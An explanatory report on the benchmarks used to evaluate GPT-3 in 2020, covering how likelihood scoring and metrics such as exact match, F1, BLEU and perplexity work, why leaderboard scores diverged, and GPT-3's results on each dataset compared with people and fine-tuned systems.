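# The GPT-3-era language benchmarks: what they measure, how they saturated, and how their scores relate to what users prefer

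## How is a language model scored on a benchmark?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule and a procedure for running a model on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models with one another, with earlier systems and with people. From 2020 to 2022, most of these comparisons for large language models used a few dozen public academic datasets. Their tasks include guessing the last word of a passage, answering trivia questions, picking the sensible ending of a story and translating a sentence from French. OpenAI reported GPT-3's results on these datasets in 2020, so this report calls them "the GPT-3 suite".

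The suite still matters, partly because of a finding OpenAI published two years later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that training GPT-3 to follow users' requests made people much prefer its output but lowered its scores on several of the public datasets. How to interpret that finding depends a good deal on how the scores are produced.

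### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The language model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce a sentence, the software picks one token, such as the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains that a tester can either compare the probabilities the model assigns to given answers or let the model write an answer and then mark it. The GPT-3 suite uses both methods.

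A base model, such as GPT-3, has been trained only to predict the next token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. It has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages also contain lists of questions.

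Instruction tuning trains a base model further to carry out requests in ordinary language. In the simplest version, people write good responses to many requests, and the model learns to predict those responses. Developers do this because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from helping a user, and Ouyang and colleagues call the first "misaligned" with the second.

A further step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with people ranking several outputs for the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which output a person would choose. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in both ways and called the result InstructGPT.

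### Items, metric and procedure

A benchmark consists of test items, a metric and a procedure. One item from DROP, a reading test in the GPT-3 suite, has a passage about a town in which 12.0% of the population were under 18, 55.2% were 18 to 24, 15.3% were 25 to 44, 10.3% were 45 to 64 and 7.1% were older. The question is which age group was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The metric is a formula that turns the model's answer and the reference answer into a number. The procedure covers the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples in it, and how the tester gets an answer from the model.

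Before GPT-3, the usual procedure was fine-tuning. Researchers trained a model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, which changed its weights, and then tested it on that task. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put everything the model needed into the prompt. They defined three settings:

- Zero-shot: the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and the test item, with no solved examples.
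- One-shot: the prompt contains one solved example as well.
- Few-shot: the prompt contains K solved examples, as many as fit into the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. GPT-3's window holds 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

For each test item, the GPT-3 paper drew the K examples at random from the task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. More examples usually but not always improved the score, so where a dataset had a separate development set (items reserved for tuning), the paper tried a few values of K there and used the best one on the test set. Few-shot scores on those datasets therefore include a small amount of tuning.

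A low zero-shot score can come from a lack of ability or from a misunderstanding about the form of the answer. Brown and colleagues note that even a person may not know what format a task calls for without an example, and they describe the zero-shot setting as "unfairly hard" in some cases.

### Likelihood scoring

For most multiple-choice items in the suite, GPT-3 did not write anything. The tester gave it the question, attached each option in turn, and compared how probable the options were. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation in full. Let x be the prompt and let y be one option, consisting of m tokens. A single run of the model on x followed by y yields the probability of each token of y, given everything before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability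 of the option:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The tester repeats this for every option and takes the one with the highest sum as the model's answer. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so a long option tends to score lower than a short one regardless of content. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore divided the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the average log-probability per token.

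For three datasets of exam-type questions, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, they used another correction:

P(completion | context) / P(completion | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the option after only "Answer:" (or "A:"), without the question. The ratio measures how much more probable the option becomes when the question is included. This removes the advantage of options that are common phrases in any context.

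An invented example shows that the choice matters. Suppose the question is "What does a leaf take in from the air to make sugar?" and a model gives the values below, in natural logarithms. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio, which is the second column minus the fourth.

| Option (tokens) | log P given the question | Per token | log P given "Answer:" | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
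| water (1) | −2.0 | −2.0 | −6.5 | 4.5 |
| carbon dioxide (2) | −3.0 | −1.5 | −10.0 | **7.0** |
| the light of the sun (5) | −6.0 | **−1.2** | −11.0 | 5.0 |
| nitrogen (1) | −4.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | 5.5 |

The same model gives a different answer under each of the three scoring methods. The uncorrected sum gives "water". Per-token scoring gives "the light of the sun", because the later words of this familiar phrase are nearly certain once the first ones are there, which raises the average. The ratio gives "carbon dioxide", the correct answer, because the question made that option about 1,100 times more probable (e to the power 7.0), a larger factor than for any other option.

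Brown and colleagues chose the ratio for the three datasets because it gave higher scores on development items. That is a defensible reason, but it means they tuned the scoring rule itself. Later variants include dividing by an option's length in bytes, which removes the dependence on how a particular model splits text into tokens.

Likelihood scoring suits base models, which may have the relevant knowledge but fail to write a usable answer. However, it differs from ordinary use, in which a model has to write its answer. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the two methods gave different results on the same multiple-choice questions. Outsiders also cannot score many commercial models this way, because the providers do not release the probabilities.

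### The metrics

**Accuracy** is the share of items that the model gets right. It means little unless compared with the score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. If one answer is more common than the others, always choosing it scores higher than random guessing. For example, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes MRPC, a set of sentence pairs of which 68% have the same meaning, so a program that always answers "same" scores 68%.

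Accuracy is also an estimate from a sample. By the usual formula for a proportion, a score of 80% on the 146 test items of the Winograd schema task in SuperGLUE has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points. For the same score on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of story endings, the margin is about 0.8 points.

**Exact match** scores a written answer 1 if it is the same as a reference answer and 0 if it is not. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made the comparison slightly more lenient by ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If an item has several reference answers, matching any of them scores 1.

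**Token F1**, from the same paper, gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered collections of words, which the metric calls tokens. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers the earlier DROP item with "The age group with the second most people is 25 to 44". Scoring ignores the two articles, which leaves ten words. Three of them ("25", "to", "44") are in the reference, so precision is 3/10. The answer contains all three reference words, so recall is 1. F1 is then 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, and exact match is 0. An answer of only "25 to 44" would score 1 on both F1 and exact match. A human reader would accept either answer, but the longer one loses more than half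 the F1 credit.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses these metrics, except that F1 is 0 if the numbers in the answer do not match those in the reference. In this example they match, so F1 stays at 0.46.

**BLEU and ROUGE** compare longer texts by counting the short word sequences they share. BLEU is the usual metric for translation. It calculates what proportion of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences occur in a reference translation, combines the four proportions by multiplication, and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE is common for summaries and, in its original form, measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

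A German-to-English item in the GPT-3 paper has the reference translation "In no case may they be used for commercial purposes." If a model writes "They must never be used commercially", the meaning is the same, but only three of the model's six words ("they", "be", "used") and one of its five word pairs ("be used") occur in the reference, and no sequence of three words matches. Testers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of this, but a fluent translator who words things differently from the reference will still lose points. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) left out some text-generation tasks because of doubts about such metrics.

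**Perplexity** involves no questions or answers. The tester runs the model over an existing text, averages the negative log-probability of each token and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Lower perplexity is better. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how text is split into tokens, so it is hard to compare between models that split text differently.

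The same content can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem, and all of these metrics except perplexity are ways around it. Multiple choice avoids the problem by restricting the possible answers, while word-overlap metrics replace it with the easier one of counting shared words.

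### One test, three sets of scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, noticed that the top model, Meta's LLaMA, had a far lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects with four-option questions. It is not part of the GPT-3 suite, but testers can score it by likelihood in the same way.

Hugging Face found three programs in use for running the test. All of them used the same questions and put five solved examples in the prompt. The wording around the questions differed slightly. For example, one program left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs differed more in their scoring.

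- The original program, by the test's creators, compared the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D and ignored every other token.
- HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University, took the model's most probable next token. If this was not the right letter, the model got nothing, even if the right letter ranked above the other three.
- The program behind the leaderboard, the EleutherAI evaluation harness, compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together.

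| Model | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under the harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it clearly beat under the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B scored near chance under the other two but well above chance under the harness. The original program and HELM use different prompts, yet their scores are within two and a half points of each other for all eight models compared. Most of the gap was therefore probably caused by scoring the full text of the options rather than by the small changes of wording.

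The harness nevertheless helped fix the problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built it as a free library that lets anyone run many benchmarks on almost any model, with a default prompt and scoring rule for each benchmark. A researcher who names the task and the library version gives others nearly everything they need to repeat the test. The maintainers rewrote the library's MMLU task to follow the original program, and Hugging Face then began recalculating the leaderboard. The library also prints a margin of error with each score, which papers in this field often omit.

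Testers who share a library still have to decide which procedure is right. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, used it to run ARC's harder questions in two formats. In the first, which follows the GPT-3 paper, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts. In the second, which follows MMLU, the prompt lists the options, and the tester compares the probabilities of their letters. Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 56.7% in the first format and 81.3% in the second. GPT-NeoX-20B's score fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. On ARC's easier questions, it fell from 72.4% to 26.5%, which is close to guessing. If the second format had been customary in 2020, researchers might have concluded that GPT-NeoX had learned almost nothing.

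These differences also affect the scores companies publish for their own models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported an MMLU score of 71.8% for Gemini, while outside researchers measured 65.22%, both with five examples. Developers often disclosed too little about their prompts for anyone to find the cause. A gap of a few points between two models means little unless the same program produced both scores.

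### From single datasets to a broad battery

Most of the datasets in the GPT-3 suite are older than GPT-3 and were designed for a different sort of system. In the mid-2010s, a typical dataset covered one task, and researchers built and trained systems for that task alone. For SQuAD, for example, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowd workers to write 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles, where the answer to each question is a passage from the article. Their own system reached an F1 of 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for people. These scores measured only how well a system could find answers in Wikipedia paragraphs.

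GLUE, from 2018, was an attempt to test language ability more generally. It combined nine existing English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Some tasks were deliberately chosen because they had little training data, so that a system would do well only if it carried over knowledge from elsewhere. Researchers uploaded their system's answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and ranked the systems by their average. The correct answers for some tasks had never been public. Other researchers released similar collections, SentEval and decaNLP, around the same time. SentEval tested only methods for turning single sentences into lists of numbers, and decaNLP recast ten tasks as question answering. GLUE placed no restriction on the kind of system and became far more prominent.

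GLUE remained a useful test for about a year. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for people without special training. Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE to replace it. They asked other researchers for task proposals, received about 30, and discarded tasks that were too easy for a system based on BERT or too hard for untrained people. Eight tasks remained, including two kept from GLUE because they were the hardest there. As in GLUE, the overall score is a plain average, because the team had no fair basis for weighting the tasks, so a task with 250 test items counts as much as one with 10,000.

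The creators of both collections presented them as tests of general-purpose language understanding, and the field treated them as such. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), GLUE became a marker of progress for language-processing research as a whole.

The GPT-3 paper changed how models were tested more than what they were tested on. Brown and colleagues took more than two dozen existing datasets, counting SuperGLUE as one, added some tasks of their own and sorted everything into nine groups. They then ran a single model on all of it without training it for any task. Most of the datasets were designed for fine-tuning and came with no instructions for such a test, so the OpenAI team had to write the prompts and choose a scoring method for each task. The team described these choices in an appendix but did not release the code. Many later papers trace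 their procedures to that appendix.

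## Which tasks was GPT-3 tested on, and what does each measure?

The nine groups range from tasks close to GPT-3's training, such as predicting the next word of a story, to puzzles that the OpenAI team invented. The groups in between cover trivia, translation, pronoun reference, everyday physics, reading comprehension and simple logic.

The number of solved examples behind the "few-shot" scores below varies by task. It is 5 for QuAC, which has long passages, and 100 for OpenBookQA, which has one-line questions. Some scores are for test sets and others for development sets, because the answers to many test sets are private, as with GLUE, and GPT-3 was often too large to run on the servers that mark submissions. Brown and colleagues submitted results for SuperGLUE, TriviaQA and PIQA and reported development scores for the other private sets.

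### Completing a text

Penn Treebank measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is what GPT-3 was trained to do. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 (lower is better), while the best earlier model not trained on Penn Treebank had 35.8.

LAMBADA tests this only on words that a reader needs the whole passage to predict. The solver sees about five sentences from a novel and must supply the last word. In one item, a woman tells a man that she was afraid of losing the baby. He replies that he was scared too, and she points out that nobody had planned this baby. The passage ends with his answer, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" The missing word is "miscarriage", but many other words would fit without the earlier sentences.

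For *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) took passages from unpublished novels, so that knowledge of famous books would not help. They discarded a passage if any of four simple language models gave its last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Paid workers then tested a sample of the rest. First one person and then a second had to guess the exact last word from the whole passage. Up to ten people then tried to guess it from the last sentence alone, with three attempts each, and the passage was kept only if all of them failed. About one in 25 survived, which left 10,022 passages at a cost of $1.24 each.

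In more than 80% of these passages, the missing word appears earlier, and 48% of the missing words are names. A solver therefore mostly has to keep track of who and what is in the scene. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tried in 2016 got more than 1% right.

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot. Nothing in the plain passage shows that it must end after one more word, so a base model also gives probability to continuations in which the sentence runs on. Earlier researchers handled this by banning certain common words as answers. Brown and colleagues instead rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with a gap, an arrow and then the missing word, and put 15 solved exercises before the real one. One solved exercise was not enough for any of their models to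 follow the pattern, so the one-shot scores are lower than the zero-shot scores, which used a different format.

On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored ten points higher with 15 examples than with none, while the smallest model in the GPT-3 family scored about 20 points lower. A version with 2.7 billion parameters reached 78.1%, above the previous record of 68.0%, held by the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. The stories are the same in every setting, so much of GPT-3's gain probably came from the examples showing what sort of answer was expected. A few-shot LAMBADA score therefore measures both the ability to follow a story and the ability to infer a format from examples.

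HellaSwag and StoryCloze test text completion with multiple-choice questions. One HellaSwag item describes a video of a woman and a girl making cake pops and breaks off at the start of a sentence. In the correct ending, they bake the cake pops, then frost and decorate them. In one of the three wrong endings, they taste the cake pops while putting them on plates.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is meant to test commonsense knowledge of what happens next. Its predecessor, SWAG, soon proved too easy for BERT, which got 86.7% of it right. When the team removed the beginnings and left only the endings, BERT still got 74.8%, because it had largely learned to recognise the style of machine-written endings.

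For the new set, the team used a better model, OpenAI's first GPT, to write the wrong endings, and BERT to select them. In each round, they trained BERT on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, ran it on the rest, and replaced the wrong endings it easily recognised. They repeated this until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Paid workers then removed wrong endings that sounded realistic. The finished set has 70,000 items based on video captions and articles from the how-to site WikiHow. The majority vote of five workers was correct on 95.6% of items, while BERT got 47.3% after training on the set. GPT-3 scored 79.3% few-shot, compared with 85.6% for the best fine-tuned system.

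StoryCloze uses shorter stories and asks the solver to choose between two endings. In one story, Bob arrives at a gas station with an empty tank and an empty wallet, and the cashier lets him pay later. In one ending, Bob believes that there are good people in the world, and in the other he reflects on how unfriendly it is. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues designed the test to measure knowledge of cause and sequence in daily life (*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, 2016). It replaced an older test, in which the solver predicted a missing event, after researchers found that always guessing a frequent event such as "X said" scored very well.

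Workers wrote about 50,000 five-sentence stories for the Story Cloze project, and the test consists of 3,742 cases, each with one right and one wrong ending. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) reports that many researchers trained their systems on the validation cases because the 50,000 stories have only right endings. GPT-3 scored 87.7%, four points below the best fine-tuned system.

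### Recalling facts

TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions began as tests of finding answers in documents or databases. Brown and colleagues used only the questions, so GPT-3 could rely only on what its parameters had stored from training. They took this "closed-book" setting from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), in which researchers fine-tuned a model called T5 to answer questions without any text to consult.

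A TriviaQA item names the painting "Nude Descending a Staircase" and asks for the artist. The list of reference answers for Marcel Duchamp has more than a dozen entries, including "R. Mutt", a name he signed on a famous work. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 such questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They wanted questions that people had written for other people, without a particular document in mind. Almost 93% of the answers in a sample were titles of Wikipedia articles, so a solver mainly needs to know many named things and connect the question's clues to the right one.

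Joshi and colleagues report a human score of 79.7%, which later papers often quote. Their annotator had the documents at hand and was asked to answer only if they contained the necessary facts, so the score mostly measures how often the documents were sufficient. People answering from memory would presumably score much lower.

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. According to *Span Selection Pre-training for Question Answering* (2019), its creators chose queries with a Wikipedia article among the top results and had workers mark the answer in the article, if there was one. For the question "Who played tess on touched by an angel?", the reference answer in the GPT-3 paper is a stretch of Wikipedia text containing the actress's birth name, her dates of birth and death, and finally the name Della Reese. A solver needs the fact and some idea of how much text the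 annotators tended to mark.

There are 307,373 training questions and 7,842 test questions. *Enhancing Retrieval Performance* (2024) cites a human upper bound of 76% F1 on the short answers, again with the article in view. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, got 4.1% by exact match. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) notes that this score, though low, beat the 1.0% from giving the most common answer to each type of question.

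GPT-3's scores in this group differ widely. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The best fine-tuned closed-book model scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 rose from 14.6% zero-shot to 29.9% few-shot but stayed below both kinds of fine-tuned system (36.6% and 44.5%). Examples helped most on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions such as which school Burne Hogarth founded, raising GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5%.

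Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the answers in WebQuestions were unfamiliar to GPT-3. That seems plausible, since 64 examples can show the model a style but can hardly supply the facts it lacks. For Natural Questions, they suspect the questions concern more detailed Wikipedia knowledge than the model could store.

### Translation

The translation items come from WMT, an annual conference and competition for machine translation. GPT-3 translated between English and each of French, German and Romanian, in both directions. One English sentence, from a study of insect larvae in ponds, states that the males were at a more advanced stage than the females. Translating it requires technical vocabulary in both languages and reordering the sentence.

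The translation tests measured how well GPT-3 could translate even though its training wasn't designed for translation and about 93% of the words in its training data were English. Few-shot, it scored 39.2 BLEU from French into English and 32.6 from English into French. It scored 39.5 from Romanian into English but only 21.0 from English into Romanian. Brown and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, contributed to the weak Romanian output, because they reused it from GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English.

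GPT-3 translated French and German into English with higher scores than the best supervised systems its team could find, though the team doubted that those systems were the state of the art. Its zero-shot scores were low, between 14.1 and 27.2, but adding one example to the prompt raised them by several points in most translation directions.

### Pronouns

A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a grammatically ambiguous pronoun whose meaning can be worked out using common sense. For example, in "Grace is happy to swap her sweater for my jacket because she thinks that it looks dowdy on her," "it" must be the sweater, since people give away clothes that don't suit them.

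GPT-3 was tested on the 273 original schemas with a variant of likelihood scoring. The tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probability of the words that follow, here "looks dowdy on her". Because these words are the same in both versions, the scores don't need correcting for the length of the options. GPT-3 scored 88.6% few-shot, about the same as with one example or none, and a few points below the estimate for people.

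WinoGrande is a later and harder collection, filtered to remove items that language models found easy. GPT-3 scored 70.2% zero-shot and 77.7% few-shot, compared with 84.6% for the best fine-tuned system and 94.0% for people.

### Everyday physics and school science

PIQA tests whether a system that has only read about the world knows how physical objects behave. One item is about applying sealant to wood, and its two options differ only in whether to "brush on" or "drip on" the sealant. GPT-3 scored 82.8%, above the previous record of 79.4% but more than ten points below people. Brown and colleagues noticed informally that it still had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. They also put an asterisk next to its PIQA and Winograd scores because GPT-3 may have seen some of the material in training.

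ARC contains multiple-choice questions from science exams for the third to ninth grades. In one question, George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them, and the solver has to choose between dry palms, wet palms and palms covered with oil or lotion. The solver has to apply elementary facts to the situation, in this case that liquids reduce friction and that friction produces heat. The Challenge part contains the questions that simple statistical methods and text search had failed to answer. GPT-3 got 51.5% on the Challenge part and 70.1% on the Easy part, and examples in the prompt made little difference to either score.

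OpenBookQA is similar. One question is what organisms need energy to do, and the answer is "mature and develop". The dataset comes with a collection of science facts, the "open book", but GPT-3's prompts contained only questions and answers. GPT-3 scored 57.6% without examples and 65.4% with them, which was still more than 20 points below the record.

### Reading a passage

In the five reading datasets, the prompt contains a text and the solver answers questions about it. The datasets differ in what makes the questions difficult.

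- CoQA has conversations. After a question about the most populous municipality in Finland, the next one is "how many people live there?", and the solver has to work out what "there" refers to. Answers can be free text.
- QuAC also has conversations, between a student and a teacher, but the answer must be a stretch of the passage. One passage is about the American football player William Perry, and a question is which team he played for.
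- SQuAD 2.0 adds questions without an answer in the paragraph to the original SQuAD. The solver has to recognise these and decline to answer.
- DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. A passage says that a missionary travelled to New France in 1625 and spent the years from 1629 to 1633 in France. The question is how long he had stayed before that first return, and the answer is 4.
- RACE consists of English exams for middle and high schools. In one text, a teacher has her pupils carry potatoes around for two weeks as a lesson about hatred, and the question is what they had to write on them.

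GPT-3 scored an F1 of 85.0 on CoQA, within a few points of human performance. It scored 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0. On QuAC it scored 44.3, which was 13 points below a baseline from before BERT. On RACE, GPT-3 correctly answered 46.8% of the high-school questions and 58.1% of the middle-school questions, compared with 90.0% and 93.1% for the best fine-tuned system.

The gap was widest on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 36.5 and the best system scored 89.1. The leading systems combined a neural network with separate components for calculation, while GPT-3 had to write the number without any intermediate steps.

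### SuperGLUE and natural language inference

Each of SuperGLUE's eight tasks tests a single aspect of language understanding. GPT-3 received 32 examples per task. The first number in brackets is GPT-3's accuracy, and the second is the accuracy of the best fine-tuned system.

- **BoolQ:** yes-or-no questions about a passage, for example whether the normal force equals the force of gravity (76.4, 91.0).
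- **CB:** whether the writer of a text is committed to a claim that occurs in it. One text says that falling rents do not mean "Manhattan comes cheap", so the claim that it does is false (75.6, 96.9).
- **COPA:** the more plausible cause or effect. "My body cast a shadow over the grass because" continues with the sun rising or with somebody having cut the grass (92.0, 94.8).
- **MultiRC:** questions about a passage with several proposed answers, each of which the solver marks as true or false. A question counts only if every mark is right (30.5, 62.3).
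- **ReCoRD:** a news article followed by a sentence with a missing name (90.2, 92.5).
- **RTE:** whether a passage implies a statement (69.0, 92.5).
- **WiC:** whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one item, an outfitter provides everything for a safari in the first sentence and sells boots in the second, and the reference answer is no (49.4, 76.1).
- **WSC:** Winograd schemas in which the solver has to name the noun that a pronoun refers to (80.1, 93.8).

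GPT-3 scored 71.8 overall on SuperGLUE, compared with 89.0 for the best system and 69.0 for a BERT-Large model fine-tuned on about 125,000 of the benchmark's examples. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outscore BERT-Large.

RTE is also the simplest case of natural language inference, the paper's eighth group. The solver reads a text and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the text. In one RTE item, the text mentions a bet about the top quark, and the statement is that the top quark is the last of six kinds of quark predicted by theory. The statement is reasonable physics, but the text does not support it, so the right answer is "False". A solver who relies on knowledge of physics instead of the text could get this item wrong.

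ANLI is a harder version in which the answer can be true, false or neither. Its creators collected items over three rounds, looking for ones that models of the time got wrong. In one item, the text describes a Las Vegas casino hotel and its location, the statement is that the casino is budget-friendly, and the answer is "neither". Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as random guessing. The full model scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% in the three rounds. Only the last result is clearly above chance, given a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

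### The invented tasks

Brown and colleagues devised the last group of tasks to test GPT-3 on problems it was unlikely to have seen in training. They wrote 2,000 problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic, such as "What is 98 plus 45?" With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. Many wrong answers lacked a carried 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating the answers incorrectly rather than recalling them from memory. The next smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit addition problems.

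The five word-scrambling tasks are even more artificial. The model has to recover a word from a distorted version, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 67.2% of items with inserted symbols, 37.9% with rotated letters and 0.4% with the word spelled backwards. GPT-3 processes tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out which letters each token contains. Without examples, it scored below 10% on all five tasks. GPT-3's developers took this as evidence that the model learned the tasks from the examples in the prompt.

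The group also includes 374 analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, such as "lull is to trust as cajole is to compliance". GPT-3 scored 65.2%, while college applicants averaged 57% and guessing would score 20%.

The news-writing task had no reference answer. The team gave GPT-3 three existing articles and the headline and subtitle of a fourth for it to write. Without the three example articles, it often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. About 80 Americans then read a mixture of real and generated articles of around 200 words. They identified the source correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, whereas readers of articles from a deliberately bad model managed 86%. This is the one score in the suite that depends on people judging whole texts, but it measures only whether the text passes for human writing. An article can pass and still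 be useless to the reader, and the generated articles did contain factual errors.

The team also ran two small exercises that it did not score. In one, GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word, such as "Gigamuru", and used the word sensibly in a sentence. In the other, it corrected faulty English, although in a sentence about renting a house cheaply it dropped the word "cheap" and so changed the meaning.

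### An uneven profile

The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with human scores and those of the best system the GPT-3 team knew of in 2020. Human scores are in whole numbers and come from quite different procedures, including single annotators, majority votes and experts, so differences of a few points from the other columns mean little. A dash means there is no standard figure. MMLU, in the last row, was added later.

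| Test | Metric | Chance | People | GPT-3 few-shot | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | accuracy | near 0 | – | **86.4** | 68.0 (Turing-NLG) |
| HellaSwag | accuracy | 25 | 96 | 79.3 | **85.6** |
| StoryCloze | accuracy | 50 | 100 | 87.7 | **91.8** |
| TriviaQA | exact match | near 0 | 80 (with documents) | **71.2** | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | exact match | near 0 | 76 (F1, with article) | 29.9 | **44.5** |
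| WebQuestions | exact match | near 0 | – | 41.5 | **45.5** |
| French to English | BLEU | – | – | **39.2** | 35.0 |
| English to French | BLEU | – | – | 32.6 | **45.6** |
| Winograd | accuracy | 50 | about 92 | 88.6 | **90.1** |
| WinoGrande | accuracy | 50 | 94 | 77.7 | **84.6** |
| PIQA | accuracy | 50 | 95 | **82.8** | 79.4 |
| ARC Easy | accuracy | 25 | – | 70.1 | **92.0** |
| ARC Challenge | accuracy | 25 | – | 51.5 | **78.5** |
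| OpenBookQA | accuracy | 25 | 92 | 65.4 | **87.2** |
| CoQA | F1 | near 0 | 89 | 85.0 | **90.7** |
| SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | – | 89 | 69.8 | **93.0** |
| QuAC | F1 | near 0 | 81 | 44.3 | **74.4** |
| DROP | F1 | near 0 | 96 | 36.5 | **89.1** |
| RACE, high school | accuracy | 25 | 94 | 46.8 | **90.0** |
| SuperGLUE | average | – | 90 | 71.8 | **89.0** |
| WiC (in SuperGLUE) | accuracy | 50 | 80 | 49.4 | **76.1** |
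| ANLI, round 3 | accuracy | 33 | – | 40.2 | **48.3** |
| SAT analogies | accuracy | 20 | 57 | 65.2 | – |
| MMLU | accuracy | 25 | 90 (experts) | 43.9 | **48.9** |

Fine-tuned systems had an advantage over GPT-3 because they had usually learned the patterns specific to each dataset along with the task. GPT-3 was given a few dozen examples at most for nearly all of these tests, so it is striking that it outscored them on any.

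GPT-3 did best where the right answer is also a natural continuation of the text (LAMBADA, StoryCloze, COPA, ReCoRD) or a well-known fact (TriviaQA). It did worst on tasks that require comparing two pieces of text or working something out from a passage. Three of the eight SuperGLUE tasks (CB, RTE and WiC) involve such comparisons, and they account for about 60% of the gap between GPT-3 and the best system. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance, although the team tried several ways of wording the task.

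Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first sentence cannot take account of the second. BERT processes both together, which may help it compare sentences or go back over a long passage. Fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.6% on WiC, but it had also trained on WiC examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of training. The team did not train a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size to test the explanation.

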